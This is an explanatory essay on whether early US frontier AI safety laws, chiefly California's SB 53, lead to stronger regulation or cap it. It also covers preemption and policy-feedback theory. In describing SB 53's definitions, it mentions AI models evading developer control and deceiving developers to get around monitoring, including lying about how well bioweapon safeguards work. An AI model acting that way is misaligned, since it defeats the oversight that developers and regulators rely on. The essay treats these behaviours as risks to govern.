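# Whether early AI safety laws lead to stronger regulation or block it

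## The first frontier AI laws and the question they raise

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first one in the United States, known as SB 53 (short for Senate Bill 53), when Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 29, 2025. Its full title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

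These modest laws require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but let the companies decide whether to release a model. Many of the laws' supporters want stronger rules later, but they disagree with other advocates of strong regulation about whether a modest first law helps bring about a stronger one or takes its place.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature had passed a far more demanding bill a year earlier. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor to check their compliance. The bill would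 also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state Board of Frontier Models to write auditing standards and adjust which models the rules covered. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have submitted their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm from models under their direct control.

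Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

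He then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended what they called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risk and public bodies get some way to check. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) recounts that Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to fit the report.

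SB 53 began narrower than SB 1047 and was narrowed further in the Assembly. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first approved it, the bill still required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The earlier of the committee's two analyses, *SB 53*, explains that this requirement would have started only in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill had lost the audit requirement and many other provisions.

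| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 as the committee first passed it | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test, besides computing power | Model cost over $100 million to train | Developer revenue over $100 million | Developer revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Outside audit | Required | Required yearly from 2030 | None |
| Who can change the law's scope | A state board, by regulation | The attorney general, by regulation | The Legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
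| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The committee's staff attributed these cuts to "opposition concerns" and called the result a very light-touch approach. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it in September, and three other business groups wanted further amendments. Accounts of the other large developers' positions conflict. Tran lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that lobbied against SB 53, while Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that OpenAI and Google did not oppose it and pressed for a single federal standard instead.

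### What SB 53 requires

The California statute, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings estimated that this group includes roughly five to eight companies.

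Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning in the law. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
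- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the capability levels at which it would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and the risks from using models inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, but a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

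**Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Under a separate rule for models used only inside the company, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments, by default every three months.

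Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the example of a system that lies about how well its safeguards against bioweapons requests are working. The reports stay confidential,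 but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary without names.

A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees who tell the authorities or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors from it. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

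Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The share is far smaller for the biggest developers, so bad publicity may deter them more than the fine.

### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 does not require developers to let an outside body check their claims. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties, but a developer that makes little use of them can comply by saying so. Developers do not need a licence to train or release a frontier model, and state officials cannot block a release even when the developer's own published assessment points to a serious danger. SB 53 also drops SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Stanford Law School's *California's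 "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* lists the audits, release ban and dedicated regulator that SB 53 leaves out, and describes them as "politically rejected".

California has taken small further steps since then. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer state laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of government-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a register, with independence and reporting standards, for anyone who audits AI systems from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, but the order does not bind developers.

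The people who shaped SB 53 mostly present it as a beginning. The California governor's office offered it as a model for the whole country in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and Cuéllar among its authors, calls the law "a critical first step" that should not be the last. On this view, the law's main product is evidence from disclosures and incident reports, which will show lawmakers which risks are real and which safeguards work so that they can write better rules. AEI also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

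The law commits California to less than this language suggests. The Legislature found that "additional legislation may be needed" for smaller companies and models behind the frontier, which might one day become dangerous as well. It did not promise stricter duties for the companies already covered. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must advise each year on the definitions of who is covered, with first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, but any further step needs a new law.

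### Ratchets and ceilings

Here, a "ratchet" is a first law that makes later, stronger laws more likely and retreat less likely. If SB 53 works as a ratchet, its disclosure duties help bring about audits or release standards that California would otherwise have adopted later or never. If it works as a ceiling, no stronger law follows, either because a higher level of government forbids one or because demand for one fades.

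The higher law would come from Congress. Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, takes two main forms. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets states require more, while ceiling preemption sets a federal standard that states may not exceed.

Suppose a state requires every large developer to publish a safety plan and pay an outside auditor to check it each year. Congress then passes a law requiring developers everywhere to publish a safety plan, with no mention of audits. Whether the state's audit requirement survives depends on the federal law's clause about what states may add. If the clause makes the federal law a floor, states may require more, and large developers doing business in that state must still have their plans audited. If it makes the federal law a ceiling, the state's audit requirement is void and nothing replaces it.

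SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it, as any state law must. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The act overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of these companies have their headquarters, therefore could not add its own audit requirement. Congress has considered bills that would place similar limits on the states.

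Ceiling preemption creates a legal ceiling by forbidding states to regulate more strictly. A ceiling can also be political, when stronger laws are allowed but nobody pushes hard enough for one, perhaps because voters believe the problem is solved or because legislators have moved on to other subjects. Either kind of ceiling can exist without the other. Congress might cap state law while the public still demands more, and a state that is free to act might never do so.

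Legal and political ceilings also call for different evidence. A legal ceiling is visible in the wording of a federal statute and in court rulings on what the statute displaces. Showing whether the state laws provoked Congress into passing it is more difficult. A political ceiling is harder to detect because its main symptom is that something fails to happen. A researcher needs signs that demand for regulation fell after the first law passed, in opinion polls, campaign spending or the number of bills introduced, and some reason to think that demand would have held up without that law.

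Advocates who are offered a weak bill can accept it and risk that it blocks stronger regulation later, or hold out for a strong bill and risk having no law while the technology advances. They cannot wait for evidence on whether weak laws lead to stronger ones, because the votes for a weak bill may be gone by then.

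## The two arguments, premise by premise, and how to test them

The choice between a weak bill now and a strong bill later depends on several predictions, and people who argue about it rarely state them all.

### The ratchet argument

The case for accepting a weak bill as a first step has four premises:

1. A weak bill can pass where a strong one fails.
2. Once in force, the weak law produces evidence, government offices and allies that help the next bill.
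3. This help outweighs any urgency lost when the first law passes.
4. The next law comes before the harm does.

California's experience supports the first premise. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Before he signed, the Center for AI Safety wrote in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* that he was more likely to do so because the bill contained only transparency requirements and relied on his own working group's advice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the focus on transparency in that year's state bills as partly a response to the fight over SB 1047.

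Supporters expect a law already in force to help in several ways. It can build the evidence base that Brookings also sees as an aim of California's approach. State offices will also keep receiving incident reports and recommending updates, which the California Governor's Office (2025) listed among the law's main features. Allies elsewhere can use the law too. On the day Newsom signed it, Gounardes and Bores (2025), the sponsors of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, cited it in support of their own bill and said New York must now act, in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*.

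*What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, said that neither law would do much on its own. It asked whether they were symbolic gestures that hold a coalition together, small improvements worth having anyway, or groundwork for something else. One commenter answered that they were groundwork. On this view, the laws establish catastrophic risk and models trained with very large amounts of computing as things for governments to regulate. The benefit comes later, if outside auditors learn to judge whether a model is dangerous, deceptive or demonstrably safe, and legislators could then base stricter rules on those judgments. SB 53 neither funds such auditors nor requires anyone to hire them, so this benefit depends on other laws or on voluntary effort.

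The most optimistic statement on lost urgency came from Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025) called SB 53 a landmark but added that "more work remains". He pointed to large majorities of both parties who wanted safeguards, and to the Senate's 99-to-1 vote that summer against stopping states from regulating AI. But he was writing four days after the signing, too early to see any effect on demand for regulation. That demand also existed before SB 53, so it might have produced a stronger law without SB 53.

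The institute remained interested. In September 2026 it called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. This is weak evidence against a ceiling, because a group that exists to campaign on AI risk would be among the last to lose interest, while legislators and voters have many other concerns.

The fourth premise gets the least attention. According to the New York State Senate, RAISE's sponsors cited warnings that the window for policy on severe risks may close soon when they urged the governor to sign the bill. They meant this as a reason to act at once, but a short window also leaves little time for a second law. California's first official recommendations for updating SB 53 are due in January 2027, and a bill that drew on them would normally take effect in 2028 at the earliest.

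Opponents of regulation also believe in the ratchet, which is why they fight modest bills. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned legislators that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which looked like a simple requirement to protect the environment but, in Albergotti's telling, ended up tying construction in lengthy legal battles. The comparison is loose, because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. A coalition letter against RAISE, published in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, warned of a precedent that could chill innovation nationwide. The same free-market think tank later complained in *California’s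 AI Contradiction* that Newsom had signed an executive order with "stringent standards" only 18 months after his veto.

Companies that would bear the cost of stricter rules have good reason to forecast them carefully. They also have reason to exaggerate, because a mild bill is easier to attack for the laws it might lead to than for its own provisions.

### The ceiling argument

Those who fear a ceiling reason from five premises:

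1. Political will for regulating AI is limited.
2. Passing a weak law uses some of it up.
3. The weak law gives industry a text that it can ask Congress to make national and final.
4. Congress seldom amends such laws.
5. Without the weak law, advocates could have won a stronger one.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2025, before any of the three state laws existed. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned that weak regulation could be as harmful as none if it legitimised what the industry was already doing. They had in mind a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from requiring more. They were criticising a newspaper article in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation. They considered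 disclosure necessary and urgent but far from enough.

Their precedent is facial recognition. As calls to ban its use in settings such as policing grew in 2019, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began saying they supported it. Washington State then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of the ban on police use that many advocates wanted. Microsoft's support for this weaker law does not show that the legislature would otherwise have passed the ban.

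Industry has since acted much as the third premise predicts. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that states should encourage developers to work with the national bodies best equipped to test advanced models. The Consumer Technology Association, or CTA (2025), told Newsom that regulation this broad should be federal. By May 2026, with federal legislation stalled, OpenAI had changed its approach. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, described the new plan in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. He called it "reverse federalism", in which large states would pass matching laws and so create a national standard in practice. He modelled it on data privacy, where lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states and Congress never passed a law of its own.

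Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, named the elements that state laws should share: published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warned of "policy creep" beyond them, said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, and suggested that Congress build the states' approach into a single national regime. This is strong evidence that a large developer wants to make the first laws the final ones. Yet the rules it wanted to make national were by then stricter than SB 53, which doesn't require audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told Politico that he would have expected OpenAI to push Illinois for a law without audits.

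It is less clear whether the state laws provoked the campaign for federal preemption. Albergotti reported that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason to block state AI regulation, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* called the law an immediate target in Washington. But Congress was already considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in June 2025, before any state had a law on catastrophic AI risk. So the frontier laws cannot have started the campaign, though they may have strengthened it.

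Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gives the clearest reason why a law that works as a first step in a state might become a ceiling if Congress adopted it. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could update SB 53 if needed, whereas amending a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. The group therefore calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already on the market. The group wants any federal law to include outside verification, minimum standards, emergency powers and an agency that can adjust the rules without waiting for Congress.

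The slowness of Congress also weakens the ceiling argument. Encode points out that Congress has gone more than two decades without passing a major law to regulate technology, except perhaps the one banning TikTok. A Congress that rarely amends technology laws also rarely passes them, and it would have to pass at least one to create a legal ceiling. Congress could still set a ceiling and then fail to raise it if industry lobbies for a first federal law and against a second, as one would expect.

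A political ceiling can form without an act of Congress if the public or a legislature considers the matter settled. Lehane told Politico that government's role in safety "gives confidence to the public", and OpenAI hoped that relatively strong state rules would help reverse growing opposition to AI. Critics fear this kind of reassurance, but OpenAI's hope isn't evidence that a safety law can calm the public.

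### Was a stronger law available?

A weak law can take the place of a stronger one only if the stronger one could have passed. People who warn that early laws become a ceiling often leave this premise unstated. Brennan and colleagues list the measures they want, including testing before release and bans on the worst uses of AI, but do not argue that any legislature was about to enact them.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, focuses on the missing premise. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, was answering writers who objected to RAISE and SB 1047 and preferred to wait for uniform federal rules, but his challenge also applies to those who fear a ceiling. Anyone who rejects a bill in favour of a better one should be able to say what the better bill would contain and why a legislature would offer it. Salib saw no such offer coming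 from Congress, and thought the likely alternative to these bills was a worse law or none. Hamid Ekbia, who directs an AI policy institute at Syracuse University, took a similar view of SB 53. Munoz (2025), in *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*, quotes him calling it "perhaps the best that we could hope for" in an anti-regulatory climate.

Some evidence points the other way. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, so a stronger version was at least under serious discussion at some point. New York's RAISE Act would have gone further than SB 53 by barring developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state's legislature passed it on June 12, 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53, according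 to Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Legislatures in two large states had therefore passed bills stronger than SB 53, and in both states the governor was the obstacle.

Lehane's account supports the view that some regulation was coming anyway. He told Politico that strongly Democratic states were always going to have rules, and the only question was "what kind". He said OpenAI had particular success with the governors of California and New York, who worried that their states would lose some of the AI economy if a law was too strict. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered Newsom's decisions.

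New York's law shows why the premise is hard to settle. Calvin says OpenAI got the law watered down, largely by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to match California's. If he is right, SB 53 helped weaken a stronger bill in another state without any federal law. But without California's example, Hochul might have demanded the same cuts or vetoed the bill. Nobody can observe what she would have done if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well.

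Groups that want to halt AI development, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mean something else by a strong law. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) emphasised the role of a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development, and SB 1047 was also a weak bill by the standard of a pause. MIRI's comments were about chip export controls, so they do not put it on either side of the dispute over transparency laws.

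### A break-even example

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows how the availability of a stronger law affects the choice. Let a strong law be worth 1, no law 0 and a weak law *w*. If advocates pass the weak law, a strong one follows with probability *p*₁, and otherwise the weak law remains. If they hold out, they win the strong law with probability *p*₀, and otherwise there is no law.

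- Passing the weak law is worth *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*w*.
- Holding out is worth *p*₀.

Passing the weak law is therefore better whenever *p*₁ is greater than (*p*₀ − *w*) / (1 − *w*).

Suppose the weak law is worth a tenth as much as the strong one and holding out has a 30% chance of success. Passing the weak law is then better as long as *p*₁ exceeds about 0.22. It could cut the chance of a strong law from 30% to 23% and still be worth passing. So evidence that weak laws make strong ones somewhat less likely would not by itself justify holding out.

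The value *w* can also be negative. If the weak law provokes a federal law that overrides other useful state rules, people could end up worse protected than if the weak law had never passed. With *w* at −0.1, the weak law must raise the chance of a strong one from 30% to more than about 36% to be worth passing.

| Value of the weak law (*w*) | Chance of a strong law by holding out (*p*₀) | Passing the weak law is better if *p*₁ exceeds |
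|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | any value, even 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The lower two rows are closer to Salib's view of the politics. If a strong law is very unlikely, a useful weak law is worth passing even if it eliminates the small chance of a strong one. By the same reasoning, a group that wants a pause but thinks one is unlikely should support a transparency law that does some good, unless it thinks the law would noticeably reduce the chance of a pause.

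Congress might have overridden the states even without the weak law, so *w* should include only the risk of preemption that the law adds. If the weak law is as likely to be worth −0.1 as 0.1, *w* averages zero and *p*₁ only has to exceed *p*₀.

The example also assumes that advocates who hold out and lose get nothing, but California's advocates got SB 53 a year after SB 1047 failed. If the losers have an even chance of getting the weak law afterwards, holding out is worth 0.335 instead of 0.30, and the first row's threshold rises to about 0.26.

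A strong law cannot prevent a catastrophe that has already happened, so *p*₁ and *p*₀ should count only strong laws that arrive before some deadline. Suppose passing the weak law gives a 40% chance of an eventual strong law, but half the time that law would come too late. Then *p*₁ is only 0.20 and, by the first row, holding out is better. But if half of the 30% chance from holding out is also lost to delay, *p*₀ drops to 0.15, and passing the weak law is better as long as *p*₁ is above about 0.06. A close deadline therefore favours the faster route to a strong law, and gives more weight to whatever good the weak law does by itself. Salib called four years "an eternity in the world of AI" and took this as a reason to accept the bill on offer.

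### Testing the arguments

Four questions help separate what a first law caused from what merely came after it. Did later laws get stricter? Did they build on the first one, for example by using its definitions, its data or the agency that runs it? Would they have passed without it? Did an outside event or an election drive them?

For Illinois, the answer to the first two questions is clearly yes. The state's July 2026 law follows California's and New York's but adds yearly independent audits, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Dougherty writes that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for the law to cover it, while MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that neither earlier law required audits. Illinois went further on either account,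 and MultiState describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical.

The other two questions are harder to answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills with outside audits by late 2025, so the idea did not depend on experience with SB 53. The California State Assembly lists the Secure AI Project among SB 53's sponsors, and the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, also helped shape the Illinois bill. The first law might have created this lasting coalition, or the coalition might have produced both laws. The Illinois bill's House sponsor pointed to real incidents, including an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. OpenAI's support may have mattered too. Wisor next wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release, which would take Illinois closer to what SB 1047 attempted.

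Recent AI incidents are an even more obvious rival explanation for California's steps of September 2026. When Newsom signed the two laws on AI auditors, he cited "concerns raised in recent incidents", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Days later, Newsom issued his order to state agencies. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) connected the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and noted that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. Advocates who hold out for a strong bill and lose may therefore still leave ideas for later use, a benefit that proponents of the ratchet argument usually credit only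 to laws that pass.

A ratchet may still be at work when an outside event prompts new regulation, because the first law may give officials a way to turn alarm into regulation quickly. To check this, a researcher could compare how states with and without a frontier law responded to the same incidents. If they moved at the same pace, the first law probably added little. This comparison is imperfect because states that pass a first law are usually already keener on regulation, and so more likely to pass a second anyway. States also copy one another, so one without a law may still respond to California's. And only three states have such laws, all with Democratic governors.

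Documents and testimony can supply some of the missing evidence. If legislators rely on incident reports collected under SB 53 when they write a stricter bill, SB 53 contributed something specific to that bill. If they drop a stricter bill because they think the existing law is enough, that is evidence of a political ceiling.

| Pattern | What follows the first law | Evidence that the first law caused it |
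|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Stricter laws | Later bills use its data, definitions or staff, and similar states without it move more slowly |
| Legal ceiling | A federal law that caps state rules | Congress copies its text, or members who had opposed a cap change sides because of it |
| Political ceiling | No stricter law, though states may pass one | Legislators drop stronger bills because they consider the problem solved |
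| Reversal | Repeal, weakening or a retreat from regulation | Opponents organise against the law itself and win |
| No effect | Stricter laws or none | States with and without the law behave alike |

Reversal is possible because a first law can mobilise its opponents as well as its supporters. Politico reported that Leading the Future, a political spending network funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent well over $1 million to defeat Bores, the New York law's lead sponsor, in his run for Congress. Such spending could deter other legislators from sponsoring a second law, even if the first one stays in place.

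A first law might also make no difference to the next one, which may depend far more on accidents, elections and advances in AI. In the break-even example, *p*₁ would then equal *p*₀, and the weak law would be worth passing if it did more good than harm on its own.

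## How a law changes the politics of the next law

Political scientists call the effect of an existing law on the politics of later laws "policy feedback". E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a 1935 book on American tariffs that "new policies create a new politics". Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, complained that his colleagues still treated policy as the result of political forces and rarely as a cause of them.

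Pierson distinguished two ways a law can change politics. The law can give people resources and incentives, such as money, authority or a reason to organise, and it can affect how they understand a problem and what they think government can do about it.

### Veterans' pensions and business lobbies

The classic example is the federal pension for Union veterans of the American Civil War, which Theda Skocpol studied in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers*. In Pierson's summary, Congress made the pensions more generous and veterans then organised to demand more. The Grand Army of the Republic, their largest organisation, gained members as the pensions grew and set up a committee in Washington to lobby for increases. The Bureau of Pensions became one of the biggest federal agencies and also pushed for expansion.

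Each increase therefore strengthened the people who would ask for the next one, as the ratchet argument predicts. But politicians also used the pensions as party patronage. This damaged the programme's reputation and weakened the case for a general old-age pension, which Americans did not get until the New Deal of the 1930s.

Regulation can also strengthen its opponents. Pierson cites David Vogel's study of the American regulatory laws of the early 1970s, which covered many industries at once. Executives in different industries discovered shared interests and founded or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. These laws are a closer parallel to AI regulation than pensions are, because companies bear the cost. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on so few companies that the law is unlikely to unite business as a whole. But a few rich opponents may be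 enough to mount strong opposition, as the spending against Bores in New York suggests.

### Five kinds of feedback

Researchers group feedback mechanisms into five kinds. Each has a self-reinforcing form, which keeps a law in place or helps it grow, and a self-undermining form, which builds pressure to cut, replace or repeal it.

Economic returns come from the investments people make in adapting to a law. Once drivers, car makers and road builders have all adapted to driving on the right, switching to the left becomes very expensive. But some policies bring smaller returns over time, like urban highways that fill up with new traffic. A government can also easily drop a rule that required little investment. Disclosure rules therefore get little protection from repeal this way. Developers have to set up procedures to comply with SB 53, but stopping would cost them almost nothing.

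Social and political mechanisms work through the groups that gain or lose from a law. People who receive a concentrated benefit organise to protect it, and people who bear a concentrated loss organise to end it. The balance between supporters and opponents can shift. The European Union's support for biofuels at first pleased farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups, but some of them turned against it as its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and the EU cut it back.

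A partial benefit can also weaken demand for a full one. Medicare and Medicaid insured many elderly and poor Americans, whom private insurers had found hardest to serve, and this weakened the push for universal health insurance. Political scientists call such measures "half solutions". Critics of weak AI laws fear the same effect, though voters may not respond to a safety law as they do to health insurance.

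Informational mechanisms depend on what officials notice and learn. Legislators can follow only a few problems at a time, so when a law seems to work, they turn to other issues and consider only small repairs to it. A visible failure draws their attention back and prompts them to look for alternatives. SB 53's incident reports could reassure legislators if several years pass without a serious incident, or alarm them if one occurs and the anonymous annual summary includes enough detail about it.

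Fiscal mechanisms work through a programme's funding and costs. Payroll contributions pay for Social Security, the federal pension scheme, so it competes less with other spending. But shortfalls in those contributions helped push Congress into reforms in 1977 and 1983. High costs can also make a programme harder to expand, as when Medicare's rapidly rising costs undermined its founders' plan to extend it gradually to everyone. Transparency laws cost governments so little that money is unlikely to determine their future.

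The last kind is administrative capacity. An agency with suitable staff, funds and powers tends to succeed and may then campaign for a larger role, as Social Security officials did when they lobbied for Medicare. If it lacks these resources, it is likely to fail in public and discredit the law.

None of these effects is automatic. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), Patashnik and Zelizer call the power of policies to change politics "contingent, conditional, and contested". They point to the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many tax breaks. George H. W. Bush was vice president when it passed, yet as president he pushed for new corporate loopholes. *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* points out that some laws never take hold.

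### When a law survives but does not grow

A law can strengthen its own political support without leading to broader laws. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, Medicare has consistent support in Congress, and the people it covers feel deeply entitled to it. But it did not lead to coverage for other groups, although some of its sponsors had hoped it would. Similarly, SB 53 could face no serious attempt at repeal while attempts to extend it fail.

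A law that undermines itself can lead to a stronger one. *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2010) questions the common view that positive feedback keeps policy stable while negative feedback changes it. Dissatisfaction with a weak law gives both supporters and opponents of regulation a chance to change it. Legislators who conclude that a disclosure law has failed could repeal it as pointless paperwork or add audits and release standards.

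*When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2014) identifies three mechanisms that can create such an opening. The paper is not about AI, but each mechanism could affect a frontier AI law.

Interest groups may discover that a law costs them more than they expected. Fossil fuel companies and electric utilities in the United States fought harder against state clean energy laws once they realised how much those laws could cost them. An AI developer might find that its published safety framework gives critics evidence against it, and lobby for repeal. Another might follow a strict framework, watch a rival get away with a vague one, and ask for minimum standards.

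People tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so politicians can attack a law by emphasising what it takes away. The same tendency can protect a law if repealing it would take something away. In 2017 congressional Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, largely because they could not agree on an alternative that avoided leaving 20 million or more people uninsured. A transparency law lacks this protection because voters would lose nothing tangible if it were repealed. Opponents could say that AI rules lead to job losses, while supporters of stricter rules could point to any harm the existing law had failed to prevent.

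**More alternatives.** Discontent with a law won't produce a new one unless someone can offer a workable replacement. Legislators who lose faith in disclosure can now copy the audit requirement in the Illinois law. Weaker options are also available, such as a federal disclosure standard that overrides the states.

### Choosing a first law for what it makes possible

If laws can change politics in these ways, advocates can choose an early law partly for its effect on later ones. This strategy, called policy sequencing, comes from climate policy. Many economists regard a carbon price as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments have struggled to introduce one high enough to matter. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) proposed using early measures to remove the barriers to stricter ones. Eric Biber, a law professor who co-wrote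 the paper, argued in *What stands in the way becomes the way* (Legal Planet, 2018) that the most efficient policy achieves nothing if it is politically impossible.

An earlier version of the work, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, explains four barriers in detail:

- **Cost:** clean technology is too expensive, or the policy is a wasteful way to promote it.
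- **Distribution:** the people who would pay are well organised, while those who would benefit are scattered.
- **Institutions:** government lacks expertise, or too many bodies can block a decision.
- **Free riding:** one country or state bears the cost while others share the benefit or attract its industries.

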